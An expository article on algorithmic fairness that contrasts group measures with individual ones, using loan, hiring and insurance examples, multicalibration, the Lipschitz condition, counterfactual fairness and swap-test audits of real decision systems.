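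For example, the bank could give every purple applicant a score of 0.62, because 62% of them would repay (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5). It could score green applicants by their savings, with 0.90 for top savers and 0.50 for everyone else. The scores are calibrated even in the strict sense, because among applicants with each score, the share who would repay equals that score.

If the bank then lends to everyone above 0.67, it accepts the 30 green top savers and no purple applicants. Purple top savers are just as likely to repay as green ones, but the bank has averaged them with people who are less likely to. With a cut-off of 0.60, every purple applicant would get a loan, but the 70 green applicants with smaller savings would not.

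Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that does this with postcodes. In their example, Black applicants live in areas with high default rates, but within each area Black and white applicants default equally often. A score based only on the area is calibrated, and the bank can use it to turn down nearly all Black applicants, including creditworthy ones. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. The same thing can happen by accident when an inexperienced designer leaves out a useful predictor.

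Pooling can also favour a group. If the average white defendant is low-risk, giving all white defendants the group's average score ensures that a court detains none of them.

Many risk assessments report only "low", "medium" or "high", and these broad categories can also hide unequal treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a designer can use different cut-offs for two groups and still have the same share of each group reoffend within each category. A court that detained everyone in the "high" category would then detain some members of one group and release equally risky members of the other.

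### Checking many subgroups

The purple applicants hurt by pooled scores are a subgroup, the top savers, so one possible fix is to keep the group measures but apply them to many more groups.

There is a separate reason to look at smaller groups. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided equally into Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts all the Black men and white women and rejects everyone else.

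| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The selection rates are equal by race and by sex, although the classifier rejects every Black woman. If qualified people are spread evenly across the four combinations of race and sex, the true positive rates are equal too. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It need not be deliberate, as they found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

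Checking the four combinations exposes this classifier. In general, Kearns and colleagues choose a large class of groups defined by protected attributes and require, for each group g,

(g's share of the population) × |overall selection rate − g's selection rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. For Black women the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. They define a similar test for false positive rates.

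An audit of selection rates by race and sex would still pass the loan program, because savings are not a protected attribute. Adding savings to the audit would not fix this. Purple top savers have a selection rate of 30%, the same as the overall rate, so the audit would not flag them. It would flag green top savers, but it would also flag top savers at a bank that lent to the best savers of both colours. Requiring equal selection rates for people with large and small savings would prevent the bank from using savings to choose borrowers.

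An auditor also cannot demand equal rates for every possible subgroup. As Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect classifier treats the people it misclassifies badly, and those people form a group. But nobody could have identified that group before the outcomes were known. The auditor therefore has to choose the class of groups in advance and keep it fairly simple.

Even a simple class can contain a huge number of groups. With 20 protected attributes, an auditor can define about a million groups by picking some of the attributes and taking the people who have all of them. Auditing all of these groups does not require a huge number of records, because the probability that any one estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially as the sample grows. Doubling the number of groups therefore adds only a fixed number of records to the sample needed. With d attributes, there are 2^d groups, but the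 sample only needs to grow in proportion to d.

Finding the worst group is harder. Kearns and colleagues prove that this kind of audit is essentially equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which a program must find a rule that predicts somewhat better than guessing, without assuming that any rule fits the data perfectly. A badly treated group provides such a rule. In the four-cell example, predicting rejection for Black women and acceptance for everyone else is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions from protected attributes points to a group with an unusual selection rate.

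Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast method always solves this learning problem, even for simple classes of rules, and the same is then true of auditing. In practice, ordinary regression methods often work. Kearns and colleagues used them on a data set about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across a very large class of groups. Anyone can check the result when such a method finds a badly treated group, but the method may miss a group, so finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

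### Multicalibration

Calibration extends to subgroups more naturally than equal selection rates do, because it allows groups with different repayment rates to have different scores. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls a score multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated on every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap and can be based on relevant attributes as well as protected ones.

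The method starts with a set of scores and looks for a group in which people with a score v repay at a rate noticeably above or below v. It moves those people's scores towards the observed rate and then searches again. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process eventually stops.

The bank gave every purple applicant a score of 0.62. If the collection includes "purple people with large savings", 90% of whom repay, the method raises their score to 0.90. Only 50% of the other purple applicants repay, so the method lowers their score to 0.50. Purple and green applicants with the same savings now have the same score, so a single cut-off would treat them alike.

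Multicalibration also reduces accuracy little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated score can be almost as accurate as the best score in any comparison set. They describe their approach as a compromise between group fairness and matching each individual's true probability.

Of the measures in this section, multicalibration comes nearest to solving the problem for scores. But it does not restrict how a bank uses the scores, so a bank could compute multicalibrated scores and then draw lots among purple applicants. It also depends on what the bank records about applicants. If the bank records nothing about purple applicants except that they are purple, the data contain no subgroups of them, and giving them all a score of 0.62 satisfies multicalibration.

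Learning a multicalibrated score has computational limits similar to those of auditing. The basic method takes time proportional to the number of groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as weak agnostic learning.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) settled how quickly the data needed for multicalibration grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the requirement is proportional to 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data for multicalibration, compared with 100 times for ordinary calibration. This is still a large improvement on the original 2017 multicalibration method, whose requirement grows as 1/ε⁷.

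The result applies when the number of groups can grow as the error shrinks. For a small fixed list of groups, one can split the population by every combination of memberships and average the outcomes in each cell. The requirement is then again proportional to 1/ε², multiplied by the number of cells. There can be up to 2^k cells for k groups, so ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024.

The proof also shows why the extra data is necessary. An ordinary calibrated score can give everyone the overall average. Collina and colleagues constructed a small collection of groups for which any score with low multicalibration error must be close to the true probability for nearly every kind of person, so the group measure almost becomes an individual one.

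Their method for reaching the 1/ε³ rate produces randomized scores, so two people with identical records may get different ones. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) deals with deterministic scores, which have a significant advantage for similar treatment because they are always the same for identical records.

### How small a group can be

Both kinds of subgroup test give less weight to small groups. If a classifier accepts 50% of people overall but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, the violation in the audit by Kearns and colleagues is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the classifier passes at a tolerance of 0.01. The 2026 result on multicalibration weights error in the same way. An average error of 0.1 within a group that is 1% of the population counts as only 0.001.

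This weighting keeps the data requirements manageable, but it makes the guarantee weaker for small groups. To guarantee the same accuracy within a group a hundred times smaller, ε must also be a hundred times smaller. Since the number of records needed grows as 1/ε³, a guarantee of this form could require a million times as many records in the worst case.

The alternative is to drop the weighting and test whether each group's gap is larger than chance would explain. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) does this for selection rates, with a standard statistical test for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups. It also calculates how many members of a group must be rejected before the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that the system puts the group at a disadvantage.

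| Share of population rejected | Smallest result that counts as evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 6 rejections in a group of 10 |
| 40% | 8 rejections in a group of 10 |
| 50% | 9 rejections in a group of 10 |
| 90% | 35 rejections in a group of 35 |

These numbers come from a rough calculation. If a system rejects half of all applicants regardless of group, it will reject 8 or more of a given group of 10 about 5.5% of the time, and 9 or more about 1% of the time. If it rejects 90% of applicants, it will reject everyone in a given group of 35 about 2.5% of the time. At that rate, rejecting everyone in a group of fewer than 35 would not be statistically significant. Selective employers and universities often have similar rejection rates, so their smaller subgroups are very hard to audit.

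Testing many groups makes this worse. An auditor who checks 1,000 groups at the 5% significance level should expect about 50 false alarms even if the system is fair to all of them. To correct for this, the auditor has to require stronger evidence of unfairness for every group, which is hardest to get for small groups.

Recent papers describe measures meant to handle the uncertainty better. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) discusses one called Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, which needs relatively few records. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. If a group's selection rate is 20 points below everyone else's and the confidence interval runs from 5 to 35 points, the gap counts as 5. If the interval includes zero, the gap counts as zero. Using this method in training keeps a model from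 losing accuracy to correct gaps that are only noise. But a small group's gap may count as zero only because the group has too few people to show whether the gap is real.

If a bank rejects half of its applicants, one applicant's rejection provides no statistical evidence of unfair treatment. Kearns and colleagues observe that one measure of individual fairness amounts to requiring equal false positive rates across groups of one person each, with each rate taken over the procedure's random choices. To achieve it, its inventors had to make assumptions about how outcomes depend on people's attributes.

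Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that even very fine subgroup measures are still group measures. He also argues that individual fairness is a special case of group fairness, since a model treats everyone with the same recorded features as interchangeable. In that sense the two kinds of measure differ only in degree, but they need very different evidence. No rate calculated for Female 4 alone could show that the employer wronged her. Comparing her with Male 3 requires both their rows of the table and a judgement that an applicant with 12 and 8 is at least as good as one with 11 and 8.

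## Rules that compare one applicant with another

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025) that a decision about one person can be right or wrong, but is fair or unfair only in relation to decisions about other people. In their example, a university rejects an applicant, who goes to a similar university and graduates with distinction. This suggests that the first university misjudged her, but not that it treated her unfairly. Her case for unfairness is much stronger if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades and test scores.

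They then distinguish individual measures from group measures by bounded evidence. Whenever a procedure violates an individual measure, there must be a set of at most k people, for some fixed number k, whose attributes and decisions prove the violation, whatever the procedure does to everyone else.

For similar treatment, k is 2. In the bank's table of twenty applicants, M6 and W4 had equal savings, but the bank lent only to M6. If only savings matter, this pair proves a violation, even if the bank decides every later application correctly.

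No list of applicants, however long, can permanently establish that a bank violates statistical parity, because further applicants can restore the balance. Suppose a bank lends to 6 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. Ten more women then apply, and nine of them get loans. Now 12 of 20 women have loans, so both selection rates are 0.6 and parity holds, although the bank has not changed any of its original decisions. Ben-David and colleagues reach the same conclusion about equal true positive rates and equalized odds.

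A tester can prove a violation of conditional statistical parity with a bounded number of applicants only by holding fixed everything the rule uses apart from sex. One man and one woman with the same attributes but different chances of selection are then enough. Otherwise, adding more applicants can change the verdict.

Proving a violation may also take more than two people. Ben-David and colleagues suggest a rule that anyone whose attributes lie between those of successful applicants should succeed too. If savings are the only attribute, a bank breaks this rule when it lends to applicants with $5,000 and $9,000 but refuses one with $7,000, and those three people are enough to prove it. With ten attributes, proving a violation never takes more than twelve people.

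Ben-David and colleagues also want an individual measure to identify who was mistreated. Similar treatment doesn't do this by itself, because it shows only that the bank treated M6 and W4 differently, not whether it should have lent to her or refused him. If we also assume that everyone prefers to get a loan, W4 is the one with the complaint. But this doesn't settle the remedy. Suppose ten applicants have the same savings and the bank lends to one of them. Nine people can complain, but the bank can end their complaints without helping anyone by refusing the tenth person too.

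### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues apply similar treatment to people's chances, so their rule covers lotteries as well as fixed decisions. A procedure gives each applicant a probability of each possible result. For every pair of applicants i and j, the Lipschitz condition requires

D(i, j) ≤ δ(i, j),

where δ(i, j) is the distance between the applicants according to the similarity metric, and D(i, j) is the distance between their chances. The simplest choice for D is the total variation distance. For each result, take the difference between the two applicants' probabilities, ignoring the sign, then add up the differences and halve the total.

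For a yes-or-no decision, this distance is the difference between the two applicants' chances of a yes. It can also be used when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose one applicant has a 50% chance of a standard loan, a 30% chance of an expensive loan and a 20% chance of refusal, while another has chances of 30%, 50% and 20%. Both have an 80% chance of some loan, but the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2 because the first applicant is more likely to get the standard loan.

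*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) illustrates the condition with university admissions. Two applicants come from the same high school and have similar grades and test scores. One has a less wealthy family, but the metric ignores family wealth, so the distance between them is 0.01. An algorithm gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The distance between their chances is ½ × (|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2, which is twenty times what the condition allows. If the wealthier applicant keeps a chance of 0.9, the other must have at least 0.89.

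Dwork and colleagues also describe a version of D that uses the ratio of the two applicants' probabilities for each result. D is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. In Fleisher's case, the ratio is about 1.3 for admission and 3 for rejection, so D is log 3, or about 1.1. This version suits metrics with distances above 1. It is also much stricter about small probabilities, since an applicant can have a zero chance of a loan only if everyone at a finite distance from them does too.

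Many procedures satisfy the condition for a given metric, and giving everyone the same chance satisfies it for any metric. Dwork and colleagues let the decision maker choose among these procedures according to its own interests. The decision maker specifies a loss for each combination of applicant and result, then finds the chances that minimise its expected loss while meeting the condition for every pair of applicants.

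Suppose a bank has three applicants, A, B and C. The distance between A and B is 0.2, between B and C 0.3, and between A and C 0.5.

| Applicant | Expected profit from lending | Chance without the condition | Chance with the condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $3,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | −$1,000 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | −$4,000 | 0 | 0 |

Without the condition, the bank would lend only to A and expect to make $3,000. With it, A's chance of a loan can be at most 0.2 higher than B's and 0.5 higher than C's. Raising B's chance by one percentage point costs the bank $10 but lets it raise A's by a point too, which earns it $30. The bank therefore raises B's chance to 0.3 and A's to 0.5, the highest A's can go while C's is zero. Its expected profit is 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.3 × $1,000 = $1,200.

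This is a linear programme because the expected profit is a weighted sum of the chances and each limit is a linear inequality. Computers can solve such problems efficiently, but the number of limits grows quickly with the number of applicants. With 200 applicants, there are 19,900 pairs.

Decision makers with different goals can satisfy the condition under the same metric. For example, one advertiser might look for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit. Dwork and colleagues don't want to rely on the decision maker's honesty, so they propose dividing the work. Their example is a tracking network that sorted web visitors into 66 categories, which a credit card company used to choose which card to show each visitor. If the network's category assignments satisfy the condition and the company knows only each visitor's category, then the company's choices satisfy it too.

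### Cut-offs, lotteries and equal chances

In the loan example, savings are the only relevant attribute, so people with equal savings are at distance 0 and must have equal chances of a loan. But purple and green applicants with equal savings have chances that differ by 0.7 among top savers and by 0.3 among everyone else. If we match each of the 100 purple applicants with the green applicant with the same savings, every pair violates the condition.

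The rule for green applicants also violates it on its own. Suppose the 30th green saver has $20,100 and the 31st has $20,000. The 30th is certain to get a loan and the 31st has no chance, so their chances differ by 1, the largest possible difference. Unless the metric assigns these two people the maximum possible distance, the bank has treated similar applicants too differently.

| Procedure | Largest difference between equal savers | Difference between savers $100 apart at the cut-off | Satisfies the condition? |
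| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan program | 0.7 | 1 (green applicants) | No |
| Top 30 savers in each group | 0 | 1 | No |
| 30% lottery for everyone | 0 | No cut-off | Yes |

So the condition is stricter than a ban on treating groups differently. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when applicants can have any value in a continuous range, a yes-or-no rule satisfies the condition only if it gives everyone the same answer. Any other rule switches from no to yes somewhere, and people on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. Fleisher reports a related objection from Johnson and Jordan (2018) that a distance-based rule for treating like cases alike would forbid sharp legal limits such as a minimum driving age. A defender could set the distance between people on either side of the age limit to 1, but then the metric would only encode the existing law.

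A bank can still favour applicants with more savings if their chance of a loan rises gradually with the amount saved. For example, it could draw one cut-off at random between $15,000 and $25,000 and apply it to everyone. An applicant with $20,000 would then have a 50% chance and one with $20,100 a 51% chance. This satisfies the condition if, in this range, the metric adds at least 0.01 to the distance between two applicants for every $100 difference in their savings. Because everyone faces the same cut-off, nobody is refused while someone with less savings gets a loan. That could easily happen if the bank drew lots separately for each applicant.

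*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) reaches a similar result for applicants who can change their attributes to get a better decision. Under certain conditions, no fixed threshold can satisfy individual fairness, but a random one can.

Often the number of places is fixed. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) considers candidates with scores between 0 and 1 and requires that any two candidates' chances of selection differ by no more than α times the difference between their scores. The best solution is a "clipped linear lottery", in which a candidate's chance rises in a straight line with the score but never goes below 0 or above 1. The line moves up or down until the chances add up to the number of places.

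| Score | Chance if α = 2 | Chance if α = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 2, the two successful candidates have an expected total score of 1.6, compared with 1.7 if the top two always win, so the lottery lowers the expected total by about 6%. With α = 5, the condition allows a sharp cut-off, because the gap of 0.2 between the second and third candidates is just large enough to justify a difference of 1 in their chances of selection. Whether a cut-off is fair in this sense therefore depends on who applies and on the value of α.

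In all of these lotteries, similar applicants have similar chances but may get very different results. The condition allows this for good reason. If a bank has more equally good applicants than loans, the only way to give them all the same result is to refuse everyone, but it can still give them all the same chance.

However, chances are much harder to observe than results. A rejected applicant can no longer prove unfairness by pointing to an accepted one with the same record, since both may have had a 30% chance of acceptance. Someone has to inspect the procedure or run it many times to detect unfairness. In Fleisher's case, an auditor who could rerun the algorithm's draws would need about 30 draws per applicant for the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 to reach two standard errors.

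### When the condition guarantees equal selection rates

Treating similar applicants similarly sometimes guarantees equal selection rates across groups, although the reverse isn't true. Dwork and colleagues proved that whether it does depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is pictured as a pile of earth spread over the possible combinations of attributes, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves. When no two people are more than 1 apart and differences in treatment are measured by total variation distance, the Earthmover distance is exactly the largest gap in selection rates that the Lipschitz condition allows.

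The firm from earlier has 40 strong and 60 weak candidates among 100 men, and 60 strong and 40 weak among 100 women. Suppose all strong candidates are alike, all weak candidates are alike, and the distance between a strong and a weak candidate is 1. To make the women's distribution match the men's, we must move 20% of it from strong to weak, so the Earthmover distance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

Pairing each woman with a man shows why the gap can't be larger. We can match 80 women with men exactly like them, and the remaining 20 strong women with weak men. The chances of being hired must be equal within each of the 80 pairs and can differ by at most 1 within each of the other 20, so the average difference is at most 0.2. The firm reaches this limit if it hires every strong candidate and no weak ones, giving selection rates of 60% for women and 40% for men. If the distance between strong and weak candidates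 were only 0.5, their chances could differ by at most 0.5, and the gap could not exceed 0.1.

In the loan example, purple and green applicants have the same distribution of savings, so the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0. Every procedure that satisfies the condition must then have equal selection rates, but a procedure with equal selection rates can still violate the condition. When the distance between the groups is large, a firm that wants equal rates may have to relax the condition for pairs of applicants from different groups. Dwork and colleagues discuss this as a form of affirmative action.

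### Never preferring the less qualified applicant

The Lipschitz condition limits how differently a procedure can treat similar people, but if two applicants are far enough apart, it allows either of them to have the better chance. In the ten-applicant table, the employer rejected Female 4, a strong candidate. She can use the condition to object that the employer accepted Male 3, whose record is almost the same as hers. It may not help her object to the three much weaker applicants whom the employer also accepted, because a metric could put them at distance 1 from her.

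Under the rule proposed in *Fairness in Learning* (2016), by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, one applicant may have a better chance of being selected than another only if he or she is better qualified. "Better qualified" means having a higher expected result, such as a higher probability of repaying a loan. Two equally qualified applicants must therefore have equal chances. A lender choosing between someone with a 0.9 probability of repaying and someone with a 0.5 probability can always choose the better borrower or toss a coin, but it can't give the worse borrower a 51% chance.

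This rule allows sharp cut-offs, where a slightly better applicant has a much better chance of selection. It doesn't require equal selection rates, so a group whose members are less creditworthy on average may get fewer loans. It also allows a decision maker to interpret the same attribute differently in different groups. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a college might give less weight to test scores from a wealthy population that employs tutors than to scores from a working-class population that doesn't.

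If a lender knew everyone's probability of repaying, it would lose nothing by following the rule, because it would want to choose the best applicants anyway. The losses come from having to learn these probabilities. Joseph and colleagues study a lender that sees one applicant from each of k groups in every round, lends to one of them, and finds out only how that loan turned out. With ordinary learning methods, the lender experiments by lending to groups it knows little about, so it sometimes favours a worse applicant. A lender that follows the merit rule has to give two applicants equal chances until it is almost certain which one is better.

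These ties can spread. Suppose the lender can't tell whether A is better than B, or whether B is better than C. It must give A the same chance as B, and B the same chance as C, so it has to treat A and C equally even if it is sure that A is better. In the simplest case, where everyone in a group has the same expected result, the number of rounds the lender needs before it does reasonably well is proportional to k³, where k is the number of groups, compared with k for ordinary methods. Doubling the number of groups multiplies the rounds needed by eight instead of two.

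Learning fairly can take many more rounds when applicants within a group differ. If repayment depends on meeting every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no previous default, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If repayment is a simple weighted sum of attributes, the growth is polynomial, which makes learning fairly much more practical. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) removes the artificial assumption of one applicant per group in each round, so a company can consider a mixed pool and hire one person, several, or everyone who is qualified.

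### Changing what the protected attribute causes

The merit rule takes people's qualifications as they are, even if discrimination has affected those qualifications. Counterfactual fairness tries to correct for this by comparing each applicant with an imaginary version of the same person who belongs to a different group. The imaginary version differs in the protected attribute and in everything that attribute causes. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) requires the two versions to have the same chance of each result.

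"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race, even if it never looks at race.

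For example, let u be a driver's aggressiveness, let r be 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, and suppose a driver's preference for red cars is c = u + 2r. Accidents depend only on u, which the insurer can't observe. Suppose a driver has r = 1 and c = 5.

1. Use the facts about the driver to work out the hidden factor, which gives u = 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change r from 1 to 0 and leave u alone.
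3. Recalculate everything that depends on r, which gives c = 3 + 0 = 3.

An insurer that bases its price on c would charge this driver for a 5 in reality and for a 3 in the imaginary case, so its price is unfair. An insurer that uses c − 2r would charge for a 3 in both cases, so its price is fair, but it has to know the driver's race to remove the effect of race on c. The causal discrimination score changes race but leaves the car as it is, so under that measure the first insurer is fair and the second is unfair.

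Counterfactual fairness can rule out accurate predictions. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, and people without jobs are more likely to default on loans. The merit rule lets a bank turn down a qualified worker whom such an employer rejected, because she is less likely to repay. Counterfactual fairness forbids this if she would have had a job and got the loan as a member of another group. The simplest way for the bank to comply is to use only facts that the protected attribute doesn't influence, or hidden factors it can infer from the data, such as the worker's underlying ability.

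Counterfactual fairness captures the complaint "I would have got the loan if I had been green". But comparing two real applicants can't prove that claim without a causal model of how the protected attribute affects everything else. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such a model is a strong assumption.

Researchers also dispute how far the rule differs from statistical parity. If hidden factors such as aggressiveness have the same distribution in every group, and decisions depend only on those factors, then selection rates must be equal. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues for a close link between the two, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) denies that they are equivalent. Equal rates alone do not satisfy the rule, since the loan program has them and still gives a purple top saver a worse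 chance than she would have if she were green.

The next table applies all three rules to the loan applicants, assuming that people with more savings are more likely to repay and that colour has no effect on savings.

| Procedure | Lipschitz condition | Merit rule | Counterfactual fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan program | Violates | Violates | Violates |
| Same savings cut-off for everyone | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
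| 30% lottery for everyone | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |

If purple applicants had smaller savings because employers discriminated against them, the cut-off would also violate counterfactual fairness. The lottery satisfies every rule because none of them requires a bank to give better applicants better chances, so a purple top saver could not use any of them to object to having the same chance as someone with hardly any savings.

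### Where a similarity metric comes from

The Lipschitz condition requires a distance between every pair of applicants. Dwork and colleagues point out that lenders already have something like a metric in credit scores, and that colleges combine grades and test scores in a similar way. Some admissions offices add points to disadvantaged students' test scores, in effect adjusting the metric on purpose. Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning can help build a metric within a group, but that comparing people from different groups may require human judgement.

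According to Ben-David and colleagues, researchers often use whatever metric is easily available without arguing that it measures relevant similarity. Some use the model's own output layer, the last stage of its calculation before a decision. This is close to circular, because whatever makes the model wrongly treat two people differently may also make them look different in that layer.

Another approach is to ask experts which of two people a third one resembles more. They may find this easier than saying whether two applicants are 0.1 or 0.2 apart, which few people can do. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, show how to recover a metric from these answers. They assume that the squared distance between two people is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the differences between their attributes,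 and the method has to find the weights. An irrelevant attribute such as family wealth would have a weight of zero.

The experts can make mistakes, but they are more reliable when the answer is clearer. If the squared distance from applicant i to applicant j is 2 and from i to k is 1, then under the model an expert correctly picks k with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. The method uses all the answers to make a rough estimate of the distances, then adjusts the weights in small steps to make those answers as probable as possible.

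Olson and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on real records about employment, credit card defaults and diabetes. They trained models to be fair according to the estimated metric and then measured fairness with the true one. In the main comparison, the two measurements differed by less than 1% on every data set reported. The researchers generated a random "true" metric for each data set and simulated the experts' answers, so the test shows that the method can recover a metric of the assumed form, but not that people's judgements have that form. The simulation also used a great many answers, covering half of the roughly 1.7 million ordered triples that can be formed from 120 artificial applicants.

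*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that nobody can label every pair. Its method works on networks, such as links between users and the items they view online. It trains a model to treat the two members of each known similar pair alike, uses the result to predict which other pairs are similar, adds the most likely ones along with some random ones, and repeats. The method treats unlabelled pairs as unknown, because a missing label doesn't mean that two people are different. On six real networks, it improved individual fairness while keeping accuracy high. The method may also be somewhat circular, because the model's own predictions help determine which people it must treat alike.

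In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people 14 pairs of defendants from Maryland with similar criminal histories. In each pair, a model had labelled one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk, and participants said whether this was fair. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

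| Information shown | Ratings of "fair" |
| --- | --- |
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Also race | 55.9% |
| Also sex | 54.2% |
| Also age | 58.5% |

None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude, mainly on legal and policy grounds, that the metric should include age and sex but ignore race. In one of their arguments, two defendants are identical except for race, and the Black defendant is labelled high-risk and the white defendant low-risk. If the metric ignores race, the distance between them is 0 and the model has clearly violated the condition. If race adds to the distance, the condition may permit the different labels.

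In the first row, participants called more than half of the opposite labels fair, even though the researchers had chosen the pairs for their similarity. The experiment doesn't show whether participants thought the defendants were less similar than the metric implied or accepted that similar people could get opposite labels.

*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) separates the question of which people are similar from the question of how differently similar people may be scored. Ten annotators looked at 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data and judged whether each pair was "similarly situated". The cards showed age, sex, charge and criminal history but not race, although the heading named the population. The researchers then fitted a metric to the majority's answers, scaled so that two people have a 50% chance of counting as similar at distance 1 and a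 chance of over 99% at distance 0. In a separate study, respondents saw pairs that already counted as similar and said how large a gap between the risk scores they would accept. Even a metric that ranks every pair correctly does not determine how large that gap may be, just as the scores of the five candidates did not determine whether α should be 2 or 5.

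## What tests of real decision systems show

The examples so far show that a system can pass a group measure while treating similar people differently, but most are invented. To find out how often this happens, researchers mainly use swap tests. They take an application, change only the protected attribute or a signal of it, such as a name, and see whether the decision changes.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that four of fourteen language models had no statistically significant gap between Black and White job applicants. Yet these four models made different decisions on 4% to 12% of pairs of profiles that were identical except for a Black or White name. Race may not explain all of these differences, because a language model can also give different answers when given the same CV twice.

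### Early tests on credit and census data

In 2017, Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight systems that made financial decisions. Four of the systems, accounting for 12 versions, came from research on avoiding discrimination, and the other four used standard machine learning methods. Each version was trained either to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 or to classify the German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The researchers ran swap tests for race and sex on randomly generated applications.

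Some of the results for the census data were as follows.

| System | Designed not to discriminate by | Attribute tested | Group score | Causal discrimination score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modified decision tree | Sex | Sex | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Modified decision tree | Sex | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Modified naive Bayes | Race | Race | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Modified naive Bayes | Race | Sex | 35.20% | 34.50% |
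| Standard logistic regression | Neither | Race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

The decision tree selected almost the same share of men and women, but changing the applicant's sex changed 11% of its answers. This was unusual, as the causal score exceeded the group score by more than two percentage points in only two of the 32 cases where the study reports scores for race or sex (the first and last rows of the table). When these systems used race or sex, they mostly favored one group, so the effect also appeared in the group score.

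In some cases the causal score was slightly lower than the group score. This would be impossible if the scores were exact, so differences of a point or two may be sampling error.

The decision tree designed to be fair to both sexes depended heavily on race, and the naive Bayes system designed to be fair across races depended heavily on sex. The standard systems, which were not designed to avoid discrimination, typically discriminated less.

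For 98.1% of applications, one of the standard systems changed its answer under at least one other combination of race and country of birth. There are many such combinations, so each answer had many chances to change. Changing race alone affected only 0.05% of the same system's answers. The study's abstract mentions discrimination against as much as 98% of a set of inputs and attributes it to techniques for removing discrimination, but the highest score reported for a system designed to avoid discrimination was 77.2%, for combinations of sex, race and marital status.

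These are all percentages of randomly generated applications, some of which would be unrealistic. Verma and Rubin used real applicants in their 2018 test on the German data. Their model passed the tests for equal true positive rates and equal precision, yet swapping the applicant's sex changed the decision for 8.8% of married and divorced applicants. However, its selection rates and false positive rates were unequal, so it did not look fair on every group measure.

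The test set was also small. Each round of testing used 100 of the 1,000 records, so 8.8% is about nine people. If the figure comes from a single round, its margin of error is more than five percentage points either way.

The model's weights are another reason to treat the 8.8% figure with caution. Changing a woman's record to that of a married man raises her log-odds of a good rating by 0.04, and changing it to that of a divorced man lowers them by 0.06. Either change moves her probability by at most 1.5 percentage points, so it can alter the ratings only of people very close to the cut-off, which makes 8.8% surprisingly high. The direction of the effect also depends on whether she is changed to a married or a divorced man, and the data don't show which is the right match because they put married and divorced women in one category.

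Verma and Rubin also tested a Lipschitz condition in which the distance between applicants depended only on their ages. Changing an applicant's age by 5 years violated it for no applicants, but changing it by 25 years violated it for 6.7% of them.

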